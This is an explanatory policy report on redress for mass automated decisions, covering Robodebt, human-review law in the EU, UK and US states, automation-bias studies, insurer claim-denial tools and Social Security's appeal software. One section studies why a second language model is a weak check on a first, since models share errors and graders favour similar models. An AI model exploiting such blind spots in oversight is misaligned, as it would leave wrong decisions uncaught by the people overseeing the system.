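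In a lead case, a tribunal picks one of many appeals that raise the same question, pauses the others and applies the answer to all of them. Australia's new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, can send such a case to a panel of senior members. Other members must normally take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend, and it must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal, is confident that these measures together would have stopped Robodebt.

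An agency can still avoid a ruling in a lead case by settling with the appellant. Kyrou recognises this, and a determined tribunal could choose another case. Putting the other appeals on hold also does serious harm if the agency keeps collecting money from the people waiting. And a lead case does not automatically help anyone who never appealed. Carney concludes that the Australian reforms have restored good routes for individual complaints but neglected systemic harm.

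A class action can include people who did not appeal, and it makes the agency face the full cost of its mistake. But it usually comes late, and the lawyers may have to settle without knowing what the agency knew. The first Robodebt settlement paid nothing to almost a third of the group (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). People had to register to claim from the second, and about 125,000 did, compared with the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. Legal costs and administration may add $73.5 million to the government's bill. The company that funded the litigation gets another $35 million out of the compensation itself, and is now disputing its payout in the appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

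Automatic reopening requires the least effort from the people affected. The agency searches its records for every decision that used the faulty rule, corrects each one and sends any money owed without waiting for an application. But reviewing 20,000 files at an hour each would take about 12 full-time staff a year, although software can do much of this when the correction is a simple recalculation. Reopening can also hurt people, as it did when Social Security made Eric Conn's former clients prove their disabilities again. An agency can avoid this by changing decisions only in the person's favour, though this leaves some overpayments in place. Refunds also don't cover the consequences of a wrong decision, such as the loss of a home, so people with larger losses still need a way to claim for them.

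Stopping the system is the only one of these remedies that immediately protects the next person. It can do great harm if the same software also approves payments, because eligible people would go without money. An agency can often stop only the adverse decisions that depend on the suspect rule and let the rest continue. Doing this with Robodebt would have cost the government little. Parliament had removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts in 2016, so the government could have collected any genuine ones later.

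Before ending a pause, an agency should also have to show someone outside it, with access to the rules and the case data, that it has corrected the fault. Robodebt restarted in 2017 with its central fault intact. In October 2026 Australia resumed cancelling welfare payments as a penalty, although welfare groups warned that legal concerns remained unresolved, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The Robodebt royal commission proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, which could check that faults had been corrected if officials gave it honest answers.

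## Human review of automated decisions: the law and the evidence

Legislators often respond to automated mistakes by giving people a right to have a human look at their case. An employee may have to approve the software's recommendation before the organisation acts on it (a "human in the loop"), or someone may review the decision after the person affected objects, as in an appeal. Approval beforehand can weaken the right to a review afterwards. If an employee signs every refusal, the organisation can argue that its decisions aren't automated, and under several of the laws below people then have no right to ask for a human review.

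### European and British law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only when a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must offer the person at least human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions, for example on tax or benefits, must contain its own safeguards.

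*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that guidance suggests contesting a decision means an internal review by the organisation that made it, but that nobody has specified how to carry out that review. The organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, or three months if the case is complicated.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case involved a person who was refused a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions, which would have put its scoring outside Article 22. The Court's reasoning could also apply to risk scores that officials nearly always follow, though courts will have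 to decide how heavily officials must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply.

A second ruling, in 2025, concerned explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their data, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could show how far different data would have changed the result, which is what someone needs to know to decide whether to appeal. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see.

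The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or that price health insurance. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand and override them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. People affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it, but the Act doesn't entitle them to a new decision.

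The EU has also delayed these duties. It published an amending regulation on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation postponed the rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect before then.

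Britain now allows more automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that people can learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

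### American rules

Colorado has the most detailed definition of a proper review. In May 2026 the state replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits if software "materially influenced" the outcome, even if a human made the final choice.

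Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, someone who is refused, or offered much worse terms, must receive a notice within 30 days and can then ask for a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. They must look at the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not simply default to it. But the business has to offer all this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before acting.

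The attorney general's August 2026 draft rules gave businesses 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and called for an independent reviewer where feasible, according to Ogletree Deakins. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that reviewers could not use automated help and that businesses should put the adverse outcome on hold where possible.

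*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. The rules presume that a software score or recommendation influenced a decision if the employee who made the decision had seen it. A business can rebut this presumption with evidence about what else the employee considered, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree.

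Under an October draft, the presumption applied whenever the decision matched the output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this would catch a trained employee who had reached the same conclusion independently. That is true, since a careful reviewer and a careless one can both agree with the software every time. But only the business has records that could show the difference, so it makes sense for the business to produce them. Crenshaw also wrote that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits the reviewer's duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

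California's rules for larger businesses also apply from January 1, 2027. A business that uses software to make significant decisions must either let people opt out beforehand or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules cover only decisions made without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. California's list of significant decisions omits insurance and public benefits, which Colorado covers.

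The main document for US federal agencies is an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It applies when AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. By April 2026, agencies had to provide human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, someone who never gets a review probably can't sue to enforce it. Many benefit claimants are still protected by the constitutional right to a hearing.

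### A right to review without enough reviewers

| Rules | Who can ask for a human review | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to a significant decision by software alone, under a contract or with consent | Someone at the organisation that decided |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, though people can ask for an explanation | Trained staff oversee the system |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Someone at the organisation that decided |
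| Colorado | People refused or given much worse terms after software influenced the decision | A trained person who can override it |
| California | People subject to a significant decision without human involvement, unless they could opt out | A person who can overturn it |
| US federal guidance | People affected by significant AI decisions, where appropriate | Agency staff |

None of these rules sets a number of reviewers per thousand decisions or a minimum time for reading a file. The closest is the AI Act's provision on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most of the reviewers work for the organisation whose decisions they check. Colorado's draft required reviewers to be independent, but only where feasible.

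Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year, 10% of them ask for a review, and a proper review takes an hour. The lender needs about six full-time reviewers. If it employs only one, it can still promise everyone a human review, but its backlog will grow by more than 8,000 cases a year. A deadline would make that backlog unlawful without adding reviewers, as happened with Medicare's 90-day limit for hospital appeals.

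Colorado's exception for reviews that are not commercially reasonable could make the problem worse. The more refusals a business's software issues, the more it costs to review them, so the business could cite the scale of its own automation as a reason to offer less review. The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) could also increase demand for reviews. It required a business that refused someone because of incomplete information to say what was missing, but the business did not have to accept the missing information until the person asked for a human review. An applicant who only needed to send a list of past employers would have had to join the queue for a full reconsideration.

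### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or they may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated both errors in an experiment with students in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the ordinary instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

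Accepting the software's recommendation is easier for an official than checking it, and often safer. Officials who override a recommendation may have to justify doing so to a supervisor, but if they accept one that turns out to be wrong, they can blame the software. The habit is also hard to see in performance figures, because if the software is right 95% of the time, an official who accepts every recommendation will be too.

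Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong automated suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

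In a larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make credit and hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the other, so human oversight didn't filter out the discrimination it is often expected to catch.

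Other studies have found less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. People may defer to advice in general, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants also took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when they had good reason to distrust algorithms.

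In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided in which real cases a judge would see risk scores for people who had just been arrested. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Decisions by the scoring system alone would have been less accurate than the judge's. This trial is better evidence about officials than an online exercise, though it covers only one county and an old-fashioned scoring formula.

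*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI. As software improves, an employee who only rereads the same file is therefore more likely to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

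### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. The 41 policies he examined relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do. Requiring human oversight can then make a bad system acceptable, because an agency that could not otherwise defend a flawed algorithm can point to the official who checks its output. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official instead of the managers who bought the software or the company that sold it.

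Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as intended. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

Poland's job centres fit Green's account. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They had little time per person, and some feared that their supervisors would object. The low figure shows that the staff's power to override the software hardly affected anyone, though it doesn't prove that the software was usually wrong. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

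Officials do catch errors under better conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score needed a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

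Information also seems to explain why some judges improve on algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied made decisions worse by overriding an algorithm. The other 10% made them better, and were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked. Authority to override is of little use to a reviewer who has no more information than the software, and many people who have more information use it badly.

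Green's objection therefore applies more to approval beforehand than to appeals. An employee who approves recommendations all day sees mostly correct ones and has no particular reason to question any of them. An appeal reviewer often has new evidence and knows that someone has objected. In the invented careless agency, 10% of all refusals are wrong, compared with 26% of those that people appeal. Most of the experiments test approval beforehand, so they probably exaggerate how often an appeal reviewer would miss a mistake. They are still a warning about reviewers who see the software's recommendation before reading the appellant's evidence.

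Correcting one person's case doesn't fix an error that affects many cases, since the other decisions stay as they were. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) suggests that an external audit may be better suited to finding such errors.

Some lawyers would require a human decision even if it made no difference to accuracy. Frank Pasquale argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that in all but trivial or routine cases people should be able to explain their case, get a judgment from a human, hear the reasons and appeal. He imagines a benefit scheme that pays claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and cut off their benefits without appeal. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce this agreement, because someone who can understand what losing the money means should make the decision. This is a good reason to give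 claimants a hearing, but it doesn't justify having an employee sign off on a decision without meeting the claimant or reading the file.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At US health insurers, human approval can mean little more than a signature when there are many cases. Cigna, for example, uses a process called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it justified. If the two don't match, the system prepares a denial for a company doctor to sign.

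*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, used internal documents to show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims without reading them over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors submitted claims in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

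At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 150 doctors for those two months. The company also expected few patients to appeal, and for one procedure it had estimated that about 5% would.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because the review happens afterwards. Reviewing claims after care limits the harm, though a patient may still have to pay the bill. Even so, a doctor who signs in about a second can't have read a medical record. The reported times come from company documents that journalists obtained, and no court has ruled on them. In 2025 a federal judge in California let parts of a lawsuit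 over PxDx continue. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true.

Since 2025, a California law has barred health insurers from letting software alone deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make the decision based on the patient's own circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for that review.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. It estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after a hospital stay, by comparing the patient with millions of earlier ones. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off payment in its Medicare Advantage plans while overriding the judgment of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth denies this. It describes the tool as a guide for planning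 care and says that its medical staff make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That is the reversal rate among appealed denials, and only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint. Even if every reversal was correct, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

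In 2023, Ross and Herman of the medical news site STAT reported, citing sources and internal documents, that managers told the naviHealth employees reviewing these cases to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. If that is right, the employees were formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm, but doing so counted against them under their performance target.

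Using insurers' own data, investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its review during that period, but the figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeal process before suing, noting how long it would take. The ruling didn't decide how UnitedHealth used the tool. The federal agency that runs Medicare had already told insurers in 2024 that they can't end coverage based only on a predicted length of stay and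 must look at the individual patient.

### AI screening in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 the government began testing a similar approach in traditional Medicare, which had required little prior approval. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it, or treat the patient anyway and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

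The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they turn down treatment, much like the recovery auditors behind the hospital backlog. WISeR has safeguards the auditors lacked at first. Medicare adjusts the companies' pay for quality and can audit their decisions. But the companies still have a financial reason to refuse borderline requests, and because they don't pay for the government's appeal system, they have only a limited financial reason to avoid causing appeals.

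Critics have predicted that WISeR will lead to wrongful refusals, which is a reasonable inference from how the companies are paid but needs testing. Medicare could test this by publishing how long clinicians spend on each refusal and having independent doctors re-examine a random sample. Without that evidence, the requirement that a clinician review refusals offers patients little more assurance than Cigna's signatures did.

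### Designing systems that people can challenge

Researchers use the term "contestability by design" for building a system from the start so that people can challenge its decisions, instead of adding an appeal form at the end. A case from Houston shows why this can matter. The school district used a private company's statistical model to evaluate and sometimes dismiss teachers. The company considered the model a trade secret and would not reveal how it worked, so even a reviewer with unlimited time could not have checked the scores. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated due process, as Lyons and colleagues recount.

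*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations for government systems, developed after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. It recommends that an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, which means keeping the exact version of the software and the data it used. It also advises agencies to plan an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the system if people turn out to be unable to contest its decisions, and to track how often people challenge decisions, since a high rate may be a sign of flaws.

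The recommendations are sensible but mostly untested. Even what contestability requires is unsettled. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles and found agreement that it should protect people, but not on what it should involve. Some of the recommendations have better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making participants think before accepting an AI recommendation, for example by deciding first themselves, reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked the designs that did this least, so agencies should expect staff to complain. Under one of the two tests in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an employee's judgment would have counted as evidence of independence if the employee recorded it before seeing the output.

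Landau and colleagues recommend testing a system's contestability features on realistic cases before using it. An agency could test its reviewers at the same time by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers approve most of the planted errors, giving them more cases will not correct the software's mistakes. The agency would first have to give them more time, better evidence or a different way of working, and then repeat the test.

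## Using automation inside the appeal

Appeal reviewers can use software too, and an agency with a long queue has a reason to want them to. There are four main uses, and the last saves the most time but does the most harm when it goes wrong.

| Use | What it can save | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting appeals by merit, urgency or subject | Waiting time for urgent or strong cases, and research time if similar cases go together | Low-ranked cases wait longer |
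| Assembling evidence | Hours of collecting and reading records | A summary can leave out the page that matters |
| Drafting or checking decisions | Writing time, and some repeat work | The reasons may read well without matching what the reviewer thought |
| Deciding | Nearly all of the reviewer's time | The software may repeat the original mistake, and nobody hears the appellant |

Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that safeguards should increase with the software's autonomy. If claimants could opt out of a program that only checks forms for blank answers, the agency would have to run a second, manual system, and everyone might wait longer. Martin and colleagues would keep the heaviest safeguards for software that grants or refuses benefits on its own.

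That is sensible, but moving some appeals forward can delay the rest. Suppose every appellant waits 300 days, and an agency moves 10% of them to the front so that they wait only 30. If reviewers decide no more cases than before, the other 90% now wait 330 days, and the average is still 300. The longer wait is justified if the people at the front are dying or about to lose their homes, but not if the software picked them for the wrong reasons.

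### How Insight checks a decision

The US Social Security Administration has used software inside its disability appeals for longer than most agencies. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the agency's main tool, Insight, which checks judges' written decisions for about 30 kinds of defect. Kurt Glaze invented Insight while working as an attorney at the agency, and his co-author Gerald Ray helped run the office that adopted it, so they are partly judging their own work.

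Insight works in four steps:

1. It extracts the judge's findings from the text. This is easier than it sounds, because every decision must go through the same five questions in the same order.
2. It looks up facts such as the claimant's date of birth in the agency's case system.
3. It applies fixed rules and statistical models to find contradictions and breaches of policy.
4. It shows the user each possible defect with a link to the relevant policy, and the user decides what to do.

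If a judge applied a rule for people aged 55 or over to a claimant of 52, for example, Insight could catch the mistake. But it works from the decision and basic case data, so it can't detect that the judge overlooked a specialist's letter in the medical file.

Staff in the hearing offices run Insight on drafts, while analysts at the Appeals Council run it on decisions judges have already issued. The Council had prepared for this years earlier by mapping about 2,000 possible types of decision and recording why cases came back. Without that work, its staff might not have agreed on what counted as a defect.

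### What Social Security measured

The best evidence on Insight is a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It reports an internal study of about 50,000 Appeals Council cases from the first five months in which all analysts could use the tool.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
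| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst because of quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases also moved through the office 4.7 days faster when analysts used Insight. These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the tool. If the more careful analysts chose it more often, or used it on simpler cases, its effect is smaller than the table shows. The agency could have tested this by giving Insight to a random half of the analysts first. A second study found that two of the tool's flags were right more than 86% of the time, but it didn't test the other flags.

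In the hearing offices, Insight was supposed to reduce the number of decisions that the Appeals Council sent back. The auditors couldn't tell whether it had, because the agency had not compared decisions written with and without it. The agency also required writers to use the tool for fully favourable decisions, which claimants have no reason to appeal, while its use for refusals was still optional.

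The auditors' survey suggests that Insight saved less time in the hearing offices than at the Council. Of 204 users at the Council, 75 said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. In the hearing offices, only 7 of 70 said it made them faster and 16 said it made them slower. One user explained that the alerts arrive after the draft is complete, so fixing a problem means rewriting part of it. The rewriting may still be worthwhile, because it takes much less work than a remand, but it won't shorten the queue at first.

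Ordinary management seems to have raised output more than Insight did. The office that supports the Appeals Council completed 94 cases per employee in fiscal 2009 and 161 in fiscal 2017, and most of that rise came before Insight was widely available. Glaze and colleagues credit numerical targets, a reorganised flow of cases and better training, which cut the time new employees took to become fully productive from 18 months to five.

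### Grouping and ranking cases

The same office tried two ways of reordering its queue. In the first, an algorithm sorted pending cases into small batches with similar features, so that staff would not have to research the same rules again for each case. The agency believed that the law prevented it from sending particular types of case to specialist units, so the usual employees handled their usual cases in a different order. Processing times and repeat work appeared to fall, although the project ran for only a limited time.

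In the second, a model estimated which claimants were likely to win, and the agency generally took their cases first. It hid the estimates from the people deciding the cases so that they couldn't influence the result. The model was not very accurate. According to officials, it predicted awards in about 10% of cases, when the usual share was 2.5–3%. Even if it identified every real award, at least seven in ten of the awards it predicted were wrong. But each mistake did little harm, because it only gave one claimant an earlier answer and made everyone behind them wait slightly longer. Using the same predictions to dismiss weak appeals would have done far more harm.

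### Social Security since 2025

More recent projects focus on evidence. One claimant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, most of them free text, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). A study it cites estimated that half of such material repeats reports from earlier visits. Some state examiners use a tool called IMAGEN to find the important passages, both for first decisions and for reconsiderations. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, describes funding to improve IMAGEN and the national case system. Social Security told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions.

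These tools should help most with thick files. A claimant who has been homeless or uninsured may have hardly any records for software to summarise. Faster electronic exchange of records has the same limit. Staff could use the time saved to arrange medical examinations for people with thin files, but only if the agency doesn't cut those staff first. Jack Smalligan, who helped lead the task force, warned Social Security in the academy's announcement, *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, not to reduce its staff on the assumption that AI will fill the gap.

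Administrative law judges now complete nearly 20% more cases a day than a year earlier, according to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026). The announcement does not attribute the increase to AI, but says that more than 90% of hearings now take place remotely. Remote hearings have become so common that Social Security plans to close the centres it opened in 2007 to hear backlogged cases by video, according to the blog post *National Hearing Centers To Close* (2026).

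The agency lists its AI tools on a page now titled *Super intelligence at Social Security*. Outsiders need the evaluation that was missing in 2019, above all a comparison of remand rates with and without each tool. The same gap exists in veterans' benefits. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that a member of Congress relayed employees' complaints that claims software was producing incorrect information. Employees and their managers can't tell how often that happens without checking a random sample of the software's output.

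### Trials in courts and immigration offices

The higher regional court in Stuttgart, Germany, had more than 10,000 appeals from car buyers over diesel emissions. Its software, OLGA, groups them by details such as the vehicle model and engine so that judges can handle similar ones together. IBM, the vendor that built OLGA with the court, says it cut processing time by more than half. The cases suited this method unusually well because thousands of people had bought cars with the same few engines, whereas disability appeals differ much more from one another.

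Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a program, VICTOR, to match incoming appeals with legal questions that the court has already selected as important. In December 2024 the court also introduced MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports for staff to check. VICTOR can match an appeal with the wrong question, so the appellant needs a way to object to the match as well as to the final decision.

Britain's Home Office has tested AI tools on first asylum decisions. In a 2025 evaluation, a tool that summarised interviews saved 23 minutes per case, and another that searched country guidance saved 37. The team removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they contained errors or lacked references to the interview. If such a summary stays in the file, an appeal judge may read it before the transcript and repeat its mistakes in the appeal decision. The tribunal should therefore get the transcript,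 with any summary clearly labelled as AI-generated.

British judges have begun to use similar tools. In *Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 tax case, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents. He thought the case suitable because it was a dispute over disclosure that he could settle on paper, without judging anyone's honesty. Most benefit and asylum appeals do not meet those conditions, since they often depend on whether the tribunal believes the appellant.

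### Why a second model is a weak check

If the first decision came from software, an agency could have another model review it. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases. If each has error rate e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If two models each have an error rate of e and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, both are wrong in e² of cases. With an error rate of 5%, that is 0.25%. At ρ = 0.5 the figure is about 2.6%, more than ten times as high. At ρ = 1 the models always fail together, so the second is useless as a check.

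The difference is large in a system that makes 10 million decisions a year:

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Both models wrong | 25,000 | 262,500 |
| Models disagree | 950,000 | 475,000 |

When two models are both wrong about a yes-or-no decision, they give the same answer, so no disagreement reveals the mistake. In the last row of the table, models with correlated errors disagree half as often. This sends fewer cases to human reviewers and makes the system look more reliable to managers, but ten times as many mistakes get through.

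Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but buying the second model from another company only partly solves the problem, because the larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when different companies built them.

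Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models grading answers gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Both studies used mostly test questions, and the 60% measures which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they failed together, so it is not a value of ρ. An agency would have to measure ρ on its own cases. A random sample of 3,460 decisions would be enough to distinguish the table's two columns. Both models would be wrong in about 9 of those cases if their errors were independent, and in about 91 if ρ were 0.5. People would first have to establish the right answer in each case.

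An automated check on appeal probably benefits more from different information than from a different model. A second program checking Robodebt's arithmetic would have divided the same annual income by the same 26 fortnights and reached the same result. A program that compared that result with actual payslips could have exposed the fault.

### Platform complaints under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms have the most experience with automated decisions and mass appeals. When the pandemic sent moderators home in spring 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube removed more than 11 million videos between April and June, almost twice as many as in the previous three months. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, up from about a quarter. Appeals grew roughly in line with removals, so a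 change in who appealed is unlikely to explain the higher reversal rate. YouTube had expected more mistakes and assigned extra staff to appeals. If it had left the appeals to the same software, many of the restored videos would have stayed down.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, gives users three safeguards:

- **Reasons.** A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must state the facts, the rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.
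- **An internal complaint.** Users can complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.
- **An outside dispute body.** Users can take the case to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It normally has 90 days to decide, and its decisions do not bind the platform.

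The smallest companies are exempt from the last two. The Act doesn't specify how much a human must do for a decision on a complaint not to count as solely automated. A moderator who confirms hundreds of software recommendations an hour might satisfy the wording, but users would in effect only get a second automated decision.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, and found many inconsistencies in what the companies had reported. In early 2026 the European Commission said users had challenged about 165 million decisions through internal complaints over two years, and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million (30%).

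Proper human review at that scale is more feasible than it seems. If each of the 165 million complaints took five minutes, the platforms together would have needed about 4,100 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive, but the largest platforms already employ thousands of moderators. Five minutes is enough to look at most posts and read a short objection, though it would be far too short for a disability appeal.

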